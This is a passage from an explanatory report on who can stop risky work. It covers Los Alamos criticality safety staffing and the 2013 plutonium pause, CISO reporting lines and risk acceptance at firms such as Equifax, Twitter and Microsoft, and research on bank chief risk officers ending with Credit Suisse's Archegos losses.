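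By Bowen's count, 12 of the 14 criticality safety staff had left within about 18 months. An Energy Department expert group had reported in April 2012 that the engineers no longer trusted their managers.

### Who ordered the pause?

Neile Miller was acting head of NNSA in 2013. Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) reports her account that four federal experts warned her that Los Alamos had too few people who knew how to prevent a chain reaction. With two of them still in her office, she telephoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended shutting down the plutonium operations immediately. She recalled that he was "reluctant" because he thought the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept operating. He agreed during the call, and the work stopped within a day.

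*Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013* (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013), by the safety board's staff at the site, describes the decision differently. It records that McMillan paused the facility's programmatic work on Thursday 27 June because reviews of its procedures and criticality safety had found problems. It does not mention Miller. McMillan declined to be interviewed by the journalists, so only Miller's side of the call is public.

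Even so, her account is plausible. Winokur (2013), the safety board's chairman, sent the Energy Secretary a staff report on the laboratory that July. According to the report, the contractor had promised on 20 June a plan for repairing the programme by 1 October. So a week before the pause, the laboratory was still offering a plan rather than a halt, which fits Miller's memory of McMillan's position. The official reasons may also be true, since McMillan could have needed both the reviews' findings and a push from Washington.

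ExchangeMonitor (2014), a trade publication, confirms that Miller left NNSA the day after the pause. An official in her last week has less to fear from an angry laboratory director than one who must work with him for years, but there is no evidence that this influenced her. The journalists' article is inconsistent about when the experts gave their warning. It dates their visit to mid-2013 but elsewhere reports that one of them complained to Miller in 2011. He may have gone twice, or one date may be wrong.

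The journalists' account is also more alarming. They wrote that a few more rods nearby would have caused a disaster, while the board's staff listed the rules that workers had broken and did not estimate how close they had come to an accident. All the accounts describe a severe staffing shortage. The board reported two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts, plus three part-time subcontractors, when the laboratory thought it needed 17. A later NNSA bulletin referred to a single junior qualified engineer.

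### Did leaving work better than warning?

The engineers probably did more to stop the work by leaving than by giving advice. Managers could dispute an engineer's view that a procedure was unsafe, but not the fact that most of the engineers had left. The shortage also left safety evaluations undone. When the board's staff visited in May 2013, 110 of the 419 operations with nuclear material in PF-4 had no criticality safety evaluation. Under the laboratory's own rules, the only safe course was not to operate if its procedures or safety controls were inadequate.

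The engineers had gained some of a star scientist's leverage because they were hard to replace. The board's report cited an estimate that hiring and training enough successors would take three to five years. Don Nichols, then NNSA's head of safety, said that "people voted with their feet", but there is no sign that they planned their departure as a protest strike.

Their exit was not the only cause. Workers broke criticality rules 15 times in the first half of 2013, as many as in all of 2012, and the federal experts and the safety board were also pressing for change. Without people in Washington who understood why the vacancies mattered, the laboratory might have carried on with almost no engineers, as it had already done for months. Those months were the most dangerous stage of the episode. Safety staff who resign in protest run the risk that the work will continue without them, which endangers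 other people's lives.

The departures also made the problem harder to fix. McMillan expected the pause to last less than a year. Hazardous operations restarted slowly during 2016, and in March 2017 NNSA's head, Frank Klotz, announced that all plutonium work had resumed. That June, however, officials acknowledged that the laboratory still lacked permission to restart work with plutonium liquids. It had 10 fully qualified criticality engineers and needed 27.

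The laboratory missed 29 planned tests of existing warhead cores. It also produced no usable new cores, but it had made none since 2011, two years before the pause. An internal estimate put the cost of idling the building at up to $1.36 million a day.

Managers suffered relatively little. McMillan remained director until the end of 2017. NNSA threatened to fine the contractors more than half a million dollars, then decided not to. In 2016 it paid them $10.7 million of a possible $14.4 million in profit for the area that included making and testing warhead cores. But the department decided not to extend their contract, and a new consortium, again including the University of California, took over in November 2018. Bowen, whose warnings had achieved little at Los Alamos, went on to lead NNSA's criticality safety programme.

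### Who may stop work now?

The Energy Department's worker safety regulation allows any contractor employee, whether a technician or a safety engineer, to stop work on discovering an imminent danger or another serious hazard, provided they act responsibly and follow the site's procedures. A standard clause in the department's contracts also lets the federal contracting officer halt work if the contractor fails to correct a safety violation or creates an imminent danger. The contracting officer then decides when work may resume, and the contractor cannot claim extra time or money for the delay.

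These powers are easier to use against sudden hazards, such as eight rods on a table, than against the slow decline that worried Bowen's colleagues. Missing evaluations and unfilled jobs make an accident more likely over the years, but on any given day nobody can point to an imminent danger. An engineer who stopped work over these problems would have to answer to managers with production deadlines and defend a judgement about gradual risk.

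A small stoppage in May 2013 shows how the system can work. A member of the safety board's staff noticed a container of nuclear material in a place that had no approved limit. Laboratory staff evacuated the room and called the criticality engineers. The next day, several material handlers and production managers argued that the container's placement was not a violation because there was no liquid in the workstation. Senior managers ruled that it was a violation and paused operations in the room. It may have helped that an outsider had seen the container.

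The safety board cannot order anyone to stop work. It investigates and makes formal recommendations, which the Energy Secretary may reject. Its influence depends on seeing what happens at the sites, having members to make recommendations, and publishing what it finds.

The board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It fell to two in January 2025 and to one that October, Shetty (2025) reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. After a year without a quorum, it can in effect offer only nonbinding advice, according to an official assessment quoted in The Spokesman-Review. Before leaving, the acting chairman delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the Energy Department, according to ExchangeMonitor.

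Federal supervision has also had gaps. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) wrote to the Energy Secretary in April that NNSA had furloughed most of its federal workforce when government funding lapsed at the start of fiscal year 2026, while its contractors continued nuclear operations.

The board has since complained of losing access as well. According to Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026), its chair wrote to Congress in the summer of 2026 that the board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities, or operational databases. A campaign appeal, nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), names Los Alamos among the sites affected. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) links the restrictions to the government's push to make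 more weapons. The association, an advocacy group, also criticizes the NNSA's Project Velocity, which it believes is meant to weaken safety rules.

The plutonium building remains hazardous. In June 2026 one of its sealed workstations caught fire, which a federal safety board counted as the fourth preventable fire of that kind since 2023. Horwath (2026) reports in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* that most of the workstations lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require.

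Outsiders with less access will probably find fewer problems. Of the 15 criticality violations in the first half of 2013, the laboratory's own staff found nine, NNSA's local office found five, and the safety board's staff found one during a three-day visit.

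## Does it matter whom a company's security chief reports to?

After the 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos, some hazardous work could restart only when both the laboratory's director and the government's local manager had signed off. In many companies, by contrast, a manager who wants a project can override the objections of the chief information security officer (CISO) by signing a form accepting the risk.

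### How an objection becomes a form

Suppose a product team wants to launch a service that stores customers' records unencrypted. The CISO's staff describe the weakness, estimate how likely and how harmful an attack would be, and propose a fix. The team's manager thinks the fix would take too long, so he signs a risk acceptance, a statement that the business will proceed despite a known risk. The CISO's objection is on record, and the service launches on time.

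American federal agencies follow a similar principle. Under the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from NIST, the government's standards institute, a senior official must decide whether the risk of running a system is acceptable. An official text reproduced in Tenable's *Security Authorization* describes these officials as people who oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the operations it supports, so the person judging the risk also needs the system.

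When General Groves overrode the officers who would not clear Oppenheimer, he gave the best argument for this arrangement, which is that a security officer doesn't know what the work is worth. But a manager may not bear the full cost of a breach. Suppose launching a month early earns his division $300,000 but adds a 1 percent chance of a breach that would cost the company $50 million. The added risk costs the company $500,000 on average, so it should wait. If only a tenth of the damage would come out of the division's budget, the average cost to the division is $50,000, and the manager approves the launch.

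The University System of New Hampshire's *Risk Acceptance Standard* is meant to correct this by making the unit that accepts a risk pay the direct and indirect costs of any resulting incident. That would change the manager's calculation, although few divisions could pay $50 million. The CISO or the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the computer systems, may also revoke an acceptance at any time, even if the unit's senior leaders approved it.

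Other universities also give the security office a role in decisions about risk. Under the University of Colorado's *Risk Acceptance Process*, only an administrative officer, director or department chair can accept a risk, so a star scientist would need at least a chair's signature. The CISO must also sign if the work departs from the university's security rules. The University of Cincinnati's *Risk Acceptance* policy requires the security office to approve risks that the business owner has accepted. Washington University in St. Louis' *114 Information Security Exceptions* bars anyone from weakening a control until the security office has approved the exception. UT Austin clarified its CISO's approval role on 20 November 2026.

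Written policies at some universities give the CISO a veto over exceptions to security policy, which is more authority than federal guidelines give a biosafety officer. But we cannot tell from the policies whether CISOs use that veto against a department that brings in a lot of money.

### What a CISO can switch off

A CISO's staff also operate some controls themselves, so they can close an account, cancel a password, block traffic or disconnect a machine from the network. The researcher then has to ask for access back and is held up while he waits, whereas under a risk acceptance the work continues during the dispute.

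Security staff mostly use these controls once an attack is under way, when few people will argue for leaving the system connected. Even then, staff may hesitate. In a 2025 survey by Cytactic, reported in ASIS International's *CISOs*, 41 percent of senior security leaders had delayed their response to a crisis because they were unsure who had the final say. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations with weak cyber defences, recommends settling this in advance by giving one officer or director the authority to approve security changes and, in rare cases, to override product priorities when the risk would otherwise rise substantially.

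### Most CISOs still answer to IT

Much of the debate about strengthening CISOs concerns whom they report to. Of the 662 CISOs whom the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed between April and November 2025, 64 percent reported into IT and 36 percent to business leaders, according to Hildreth (2026) in *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*. CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026) adds that 11 percent reported to the chief executive, and 5 percent each to the finance chief, the chief risk officer and the legal department.

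Other estimates differ widely. The consultancy EMA put the share of CISOs reporting to the chief executive at 42 percent in 2025, nearly four times the IANS figure. Material Incidents' *No. 12*, a newsletter analysis of companies' annual filings, found that nearly 40 percent of CISOs reported to the CIO. The surveys probably reached different kinds of company. IANS found that CISOs with executive titles were much more likely to work outside IT, so a sample with many senior CISOs will show more reporting to the chief executive.

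The case against having the CISO report to the CIO is that their jobs conflict. A CIO has to keep systems running and deliver new ones on budget, while a CISO sometimes needs to take systems down to repair them. Zach Lewis, a university CISO, told CSO Online that a CIO might refuse a security upgrade because it would affect his bonus. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?*, a breach investigator says that when a company won't explain what went wrong, he first looks at whom the CISO reports to. However, he only sees companies that have had a breach, and many companies that haven't had one have the same reporting structure.

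Flavio Villanustre, the CISO of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, warned CSO Online that moving CISOs under the finance chief or the general counsel could damage their relationship with the IT staff, who have to carry out most of what CISOs ask for.

### Does the reporting line affect breaches?

Very few studies have tested this. *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches* (Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang, 2013) comes closest. It found that companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to suffer a breach between 2003 and 2008. Kwon (2010) describes the underlying sample of 1,462 firms in *Essays on Information Risk Management in Electronic Markets*.

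The effect was uncertain in an early version of the work, *Information Risk Management and IT Executives' Structural Status* by Kwon, Rees and Wang. Having an IT executive in the top team was associated with about 31 percent lower odds of a breach (coefficient −0.366, standard error 0.215), but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 54 percent lower to 6 percent higher. The study also didn't measure whom CISOs reported to. Many of its IT executives would have been CIOs, so the result could equally support giving more power to CIOs, the executives reformers want CISOs to stop reporting to.

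Breach counts are hard to interpret because a company with good security finds more breaches. Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, studied large American companies from 2005 to 2013. Companies whose chief executive had IT expertise were more likely to report a breach, which the researchers took as a sign of better detection. Those whose finance chief had IT expertise were less likely to report one, which they took as a sign of better prevention. Both interpretations are plausible, but together they would let almost any result count in favour of expertise. *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, which covers 2005 to 2017, found fewer breaches where the chief executive had IT expertise.

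Companies also change their structure because of breaches. Karanja (2017), in *The role of the chief information security officer*, found that some American firms breached between 2009 and 2015 responded by reorganizing security and hiring a CISO. A simple comparison of firms with and without CISOs could therefore make CISOs look like a cause of breaches. Istari's *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches* summarizes research in which firms that publicly disclosed having a CIO were more likely to be breached, but this doesn't show that having a CIO causes breaches.

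Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, studied reporting lines at 55 firms that announced a new CISO between 2010 and 2014. They found that 49 percent of the CISOs reported to the chief executive and 29 percent to the CIO. People in newly created posts were more likely to report to the chief executive, perhaps because it is easier to create a senior job than to take an existing one away from a CIO. Karanja and Rosso did not examine whether the firms later had fewer breaches. Companies that issue a press release about their CISO may also value the job more than most.

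*Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons* (Gao, 2023) compared CISOs inside and outside IT, but the outcome was financial. Greater security awareness went with lower operating income, and the link was weaker where the CISO reported outside IT. A CISO might use that finding to argue that independence is affordable. *From Oversight to Resilience* (Varghese and Bui, 2026) examines whether independent reporting goes with better responses to breaches, but it had no results yet and described the existing evidence as limited.

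Surveys of confidence are easier to find, and advocates often cite them as if they measured security. *Why Your CISO Shouldn't Report to Your CIO*, a blog post by the vendor Cyber Sierra, cites a survey by the professional association ISACA. About 40 percent of respondents whose security function reported to a CISO felt confident that they could detect and respond to threats, compared with 31 percent of those reporting to a CIO. People may feel more confident because their department has more prestige. In 2014 the security analyst John Pescatore, quoted on the BreachExchange mailing list, said there was "zero real-world correlation" between reporting to the CIO and the quality of security. Nobody has since produced breach data that would show whether he was right.

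### Directors who cannot check the answer

A CISO who reports to the board still has to make the directors understand her. *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study in Management Science, drew on interviews with 20 company directors and 18 security executives and consultants. Only five of the directors had cybersecurity expertise. The others often depended on the CISO to teach them the subject, tell them what a good programme looked like and decide what they should see. One CISO gave the board a list of questions to ask the CISO.

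In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a board has formal authority, while the executives who brief it have much of the real authority. This could help a CISO who wants to stop something, since the directors can't easily contradict her. But her superiors often shape the report. One CISO recalled standing instructions from a former CIO to "Paint your performance in the best possible light". The researchers asked another 33 CISOs what share of their peers filtered board reports to make themselves or their bosses look better, and the median answer was 40 percent. Most of the directors without expertise thought CISOs were unlikely to do this or couldn't get away with it.

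One expert director persuaded the board to commission an independent review, although the other directors at first asked what there was to worry about. The company's CISO admitted that the review would not have happened otherwise and called the experience a "kick in the ass". A non-expert director at another company met the CIO and CISO every two months, and the CIO regarded the meetings as three to four hours of training for the director. These examples come from interviews with a small sample recruited through personal contacts, but they suggest that access to the board helps much more when at least one director can follow the argument. Albany CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026), on a later IANS survey, likewise puts the depth of the discussion and clear decision rights ahead of how often the CISO reports.

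### Equifax had already moved security out of IT

Equifax, an American credit bureau, lost the personal data of about 148 million people in 2017. Its chief security officer, Susan Mauldin, reported to the head of the legal department. According to a summary of the congressional investigation quoted by Krebs on Security (2018), the company had moved the post to the legal department years earlier because a previous security chief and chief information officer could not work together. Both jobs later went to new people, but the security post stayed in the legal department.

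The consultant Brian Levine told CSO Online that a CISO should ideally report to the chief executive or the general counsel. Equifax had done roughly that, and it still had the trouble that Villanustre predicted. On 9 March 2017 the security team told more than 400 people by email to fix a flaw in a common piece of web software within 48 hours. Nobody fixed it on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records, the security team's scans missed it, and attackers got in on 13 May.

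Security staff noticed suspicious traffic on 29 July, after replacing an expired certificate that had left a monitoring device unable to inspect traffic for 19 months. They blocked the suspicious traffic, saw more the next day and took the website offline. The security team could stop a service once it knew about an attack, but it had been unable to make another department install an update, or to find out that the department hadn't.

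Mauldin left in September 2017, along with the CIO and the chief executive. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with regulators. Its next CISO reported to the chief executive. The company also spent heavily on security after the breach, so any later improvement can't be credited to the reporting line alone.

### Peiter Zatko had the chief executive's ear

Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, hired the hacker Peiter Zatko in November 2020, a few months after intruders took over celebrities' accounts. Zatko was something of a star himself, and he reported directly to Dorsey, which is the arrangement most reformers want.

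On 6 January 2021, as rioters stormed the US Capitol, Zatko worried that an employee who sympathized with them might sabotage the service, and he wanted to restrict access to the live systems. According to the complaint he later filed with federal agencies, he learned this was impossible because too many engineers had access and Twitter kept no adequate record of what they did there. If his account is right, he could not have restricted access that day whomever he reported to, because the company had never built the controls he needed.

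Parag Agrawal replaced Dorsey in November 2021. Zatko alleged that executives then gave the board a misleadingly favourable picture of security, and that he objected. Agrawal fired him in January 2022. Twitter said it fired him for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and called his allegations inaccurate. The company had agreed to pay him about $7 million before he made the allegations public that August. He testified to the Senate in September, later advised the government's cybersecurity agency and in 2024 became chief information officer of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

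Zatko's influence depended on one man's support and ended soon after that man left. No court ruled on the dispute over his performance, so it is unclear whether Agrawal removed him for his criticism or for managing badly.

### Microsoft changes its executives' pay

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary's. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major incidents for the government, concluded in a report published in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also urged the company's leaders to consider holding back new features until security had improved substantially.

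That June, the news organization ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris, a Microsoft employee, had spent years pressing colleagues to fix a weakness in a login product. He said product managers resisted partly because admitting the flaw could hurt the company's chances of winning government business. Harris left in 2020, and Russian hackers exploited the weakness in attacks discovered that December. Microsoft replied that it weighs many factors in such decisions, including disruption to customers.

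In May 2024, Microsoft appointed deputy CISOs to work alongside the heads of its engineering divisions, and started reviewing security progress with senior leaders every week and with the board every quarter. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that when security conflicted with another priority they should "do security", even if it delayed a feature. The company also tied a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses to their security work.

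In principle, the bonus rule addresses the problem of managers who sign risk acceptances because others will suffer the consequences. But the money at stake was small compared with the executives' other pay. Nadella asked for a lower cash bonus that year because of the security failures, and received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose 63 percent, to $79.1 million, mostly in shares.

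An early test came within weeks, when Microsoft was about to release Recall, a feature that takes regular pictures of a user's screen. Outside researchers showed that an intruder could easily read the stored data. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft postponed it, and the feature was not generally released until April 2025. Ten months is a substantial delay for a prominent product, but outsiders had found and publicized the problem, and Microsoft has not disclosed whether its own security staff had objected earlier. The review board won't check further progress, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

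### Can the threat of prosecution back up a refusal?

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had copied data on 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating an earlier Uber breach, and the security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the FTC days before. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for people who report flaws honestly, and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, knew of the payment. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later and fired Sullivan.

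In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, community service and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick.

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a civil suit against the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Tim Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's product and used it to enter government agencies. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the SEC pursue fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, and Brown kept his job throughout.

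Both men were accused of hiding or misdescribing information, not of failing to stop risky work. A CISO can therefore tell a chief executive that she won't help conceal a breach because she could go to prison, and after Sullivan's conviction he ought to believe her. She can't use that argument against an unsafe launch that everyone has openly approved.

The SolarWinds case may even have discouraged frank objections. To argue that Brown knew the company's public statements were wrong, the SEC quoted internal warnings, including a presentation in which he described its critical assets as very vulnerable. Other CISOs worried that anything they wrote down could be used against them. But they could also respond by insisting on a signed risk acceptance, which would protect them by showing that someone else made the decision but would not reduce the risk.

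There is more evidence that CISOs are anxious than that they are leaving. In a survey by the vendor Panaseer, 65 percent of CISOs felt that their employer might leave them "hung out to dry" after a serious breach, and 72 percent of security leaders said in 2025 that they had personal indemnity. Nearly seven in ten CISOs in the IANS survey were open to changing jobs within a year, but the moves they were considering included jobs at larger companies and other executive posts. We therefore can't tell from that result how many fear prosecution and how many want promotion.

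### New York makes the CISO sign

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state. Its cybersecurity rule, in force since 2017 and made much stricter in November 2023, requires each company to appoint a CISO to oversee its security programme and enforce its security policy. She must give the board a written report at least once a year that includes serious weaknesses and plans to fix them, and promptly report major incidents to the board or senior executives. As *Inexpert Supervision* notes, the directors must understand enough about cybersecurity to oversee it. The rule does not specify whom the CISO reports to day to day, and she may even work for an outside contractor.

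A draft from November 2022 would have let the CISO direct enough resources to the programme. In the final version, the regulator left control of the budget with the executives and required the board to confirm that they had allocated enough resources.

The CISO does have a veto over some shortcuts. Companies must generally require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, from anyone logging in to their systems. They can use a substitute only if the CISO approves it in writing as at least as secure. They must also encrypt stored private data, and if that isn't feasible, the CISO has to approve the alternative protection and review it every year. In the earlier example, the manager of a New York bank could not have launched his unencrypted service just by accepting the risk himself. His superiors could still press the CISO to approve a weak substitute, or replace her with someone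 who would.

Every April the company must also tell the regulator whether it materially complied with the rule during the previous year. Both the CISO and the highest-ranking executive must sign the statement. If the company admits that it did not comply, it must identify the sections it broke and either give a timetable for fixing the problems or confirm that it has already fixed them. A CISO who thinks the company has broken the rule can refuse to certify that it complied, and the chief executive can't sign in her place.

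## What do banks show about independent risk officers?

It is still unclear from breach records whether a company is safer when its CISO works outside IT. Banks are easier to study. They depend on traders and clients they are afraid to lose, and they employ chief risk officers (CROs) whose rank, pay and independence vary widely. A listed bank's share price also reflects what investors think of its condition each trading day, so researchers can compare how banks with strong and weak risk officers came through the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

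The most dangerous bets in a bank often make a small profit almost every year and occasionally lose a huge amount. Economists call the danger of such rare, very large losses tail risk. A trader can collect several bonuses before the loss happens, and until then a chief risk officer who wants to stop him is arguing against someone with an excellent record.

### Banks with stronger risk officers lost less

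Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the largest listed bank holding companies in the United States, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. They scored each bank every year on six points:

- whether it had a CRO or someone in an equivalent job
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
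- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

The score leaves out whom the CRO reported to, so it measures standing in the bank more than formal independence.

Tail risk here means the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, typically 4.7 percent. Between 1995 and 2010, when a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large improvement, its tail risk was about 13 percent lower the following year. For a typical bank, that would reduce the average fall from 4.7 percent to about 4.1 percent. Comparing different banks gave a smaller effect, about 5 percent.

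Banks that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 11 percent lower tail risk during it, and fewer bad loans. Their return on assets was higher by 89 percent of the average, but profits were so low in those years that even a small difference is a large percentage. Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of the crisis effects.

If CROs had protected their banks by blocking risky trades, the high-scoring banks should have held fewer of the mortgage securities that set off the crisis. An earlier version of the study by Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), covering 74 banks, reported that they did. In the later version, the difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the disproportionate share held by the very largest banks. The study therefore shows that banks with strong risk officers did better, but it doesn't show which trades those officers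 stopped.

When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's pay from the quality of the board committee, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the committee's quality. Like CISOs, CROs probably have more influence when directors can understand their arguments.

### Did cautious banks choose strong officers?

Suppose a bank's directors dislike risk, so they pay their CRO well and tell the traders to avoid exotic securities. That bank will have a high score and small losses even if the CRO never refuses a trade.

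Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks hit hardest by Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk controls than other banks over the following decade, and did not improve them any faster. If banks chose their controls to match the dangers they faced, the worst-hit ones should have strengthened theirs the most. Some banks seem to have had a lasting taste for risk and little interest in officers who might restrain it.

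To get around this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for improvements that did not come from a bank's own caution. Banks of all sizes strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, so they used the average improvement among other banks of similar size to predict each bank's later score. They reasoned that its peers' decisions would not directly affect its own losses years later. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk. Banks of similar size may share other things, such as lines of business, so the method doesn't remove the problem entirely. The researchers concluded that a changing appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, and that both explanations probably matter.

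### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared bank shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008 by whom the chief risk officer (CRO) reported to, adjusting for differences such as size and capital. Returns were 24 percentage points higher at banks whose CRO reported to the board, and 28 points lower at banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement.

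Advocates of independent officers would most like to cite this result, but it rests on 13 banks. Aebi and colleagues had data on 372 banks but knew the reporting line for only 85 of the larger ones. Of those, seven had a chief risk officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. With so few banks, the margins of error are wide. The advantage of reporting to the board could be anywhere from 7 to 41 points, and the disadvantage of reporting to the chief executive could be anywhere from almost nothing to 55 points. The seven banks may also have been more cautious to begin with, and the researchers had no good way to rule that out.

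Other signs of good governance did not help much. A CRO's seat on the executive board made no detectable difference to returns. Banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met often, by the study's estimates at least six or seven times a year. The average committee met about four times. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. A CRO who reports to such a board instead of the chief executive still faces pressure for growth, now from the directors.

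They also warn that an independent CRO may cost a bank some profit in ordinary years. While prices are rising, shareholders can see competitors' profits but not the losses a cautious officer has prevented.

### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the financial crisis, became law in July 2010. The Act and its implementing rules required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. Some banks already complied and others had to change, which created a natural experiment. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, used it to test whether the new committees and officers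 made banks safer.

Their first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If risk falls by a third both at banks that had to appoint a CRO and at banks that already had one, the estimated effect of the appointments is zero, because something else must have reduced risk at both groups. The method is valid only if risk would have changed equally in the two groups without the law.

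Fourteen banks had to add a proper risk committee, and their risk did not change detectably compared with 38 banks that already had one. Only four banks had to add a chief risk officer (CRO). Compared with 19 banks that already had one, their share prices became about 23 percent more volatile than expected, the opposite of what Congress wanted. But this effect disappears when the researchers leave out 2008 and 2009. Risk had risen more during the crisis at banks that already had a CRO, so it had more room to fall afterwards, which probably made the four banks that added one look worse by comparison.

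The second method, regression discontinuity, uses the legal threshold. A bank with $10.5 billion in assets is probably much like one with $9.5 billion, except that the law requires the larger one to set up a committee. A sudden jump or drop in risk at $10 billion would suggest that the committee caused it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets and found no significant jump or drop. They could not run the test for CROs because only three usable banks were near the $50 billion threshold.

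The paper concludes that neither the committee nor the CRO had a causal effect on risk. The evidence on committees is reasonable, but four banks are too few to show that a compulsory CRO is useless. Risk did fall across the industry after the Act, perhaps because of its other provisions or because the crisis was over.

Two other studies that Balasubramanyan and colleagues summarize also give reason for doubt. Hines and Peters (2015) concluded that the risk committees financial firms set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that after hiring a CRO, banks used more derivatives, which are contracts that can carry large hidden risks. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel entitled to be less careful.

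### A required title is not independence

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a CRO under their broad definition, so the later differences between banks came from the CRO's rank and pay and whether the bank had an active committee. The Cleveland paper compared banks that had to create the post with banks that already had it. A bank can satisfy the requirement to have a CRO by giving a junior executive a new title. The law specified a reporting line, but the Cleveland researchers could not tell from public documents whether CROs followed it.

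Cautious banks probably choose strong risk officers, who then do some good, while the title probably adds little at a bank whose leaders don't want a strong risk officer. The best-supported of these claims is that cautious banks choose strong officers. The evidence that the officers then do some good is suggestive, since none of the studies observed a chief risk officer telling a trader to stop.

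### Credit Suisse had the warnings and the power to act

In March 2021 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when one client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay its debts. Archegos managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang. The bank's directors commissioned an investigation, which included more than 80 interviews, and published the findings as the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). Hwang, the star in this case, was a customer, but he had the same bargaining power as a star scientist because he could take his business elsewhere.

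Archegos mostly traded swaps, in which the bank paid Archegos if a share rose and Archegos paid the bank if it fell. The bank bought the shares to cover its side, so it would lose money only if prices dropped and Archegos could not pay. To protect itself, the bank required margin, a deposit from the client. In 2019 Archegos asked for easier terms, pointing out that a rival charged less, and the bank cut the standard deposit on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20 percent of their value to 7.5 percent.

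Two groups of officers monitored the Archegos account. Prime Services Risk worked inside the division that earned money from hedge funds, and its head reported to the head of that division. Credit Risk Management was independent of the business and set limits on the bank's potential losses. Both groups could see that Archegos was exceeding those limits.

| Date | Test | Estimated exposure | Limit |
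|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Loss if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of outcomes | Over $200 million | $20 million |
| July 2020 | Loss in a severe market crash | $828 million | $250 million |
| August 2020 | Loss if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of outcomes | Almost $530 million | $20 million |
| September 2020 | Loss in a milder "bad week" | Almost $500 million | $250 million |

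The business proposed the milder test, and Credit Risk Management agreed to it. Both groups had also come to distrust the default estimates after the bank changed its calculation method in January 2020, which gave them an excuse to ignore the alarm.

The bank could have reduced the danger, since its contract allowed it to demand more margin at three days' notice or to end the swaps on any day. The investigators concluded that the business never meant to use these rights because it feared alienating the client. After the head of Prime Services Risk died in an accident in February 2020, the division replaced him with a salesman who had handled the Archegos account for years and had never worked in risk.

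The independent officers did object. That September, the credit analyst for Archegos complained to his supervisor that Prime Services Risk had nobody left whom he trusted to "have a backbone". His supervisor agreed, and when they followed up, they heard that progress was being made. A new oversight committee, co-chaired by the investment bank's chief risk officer, discussed Archegos the same month but set no deadline and did not discuss it again for almost six months.

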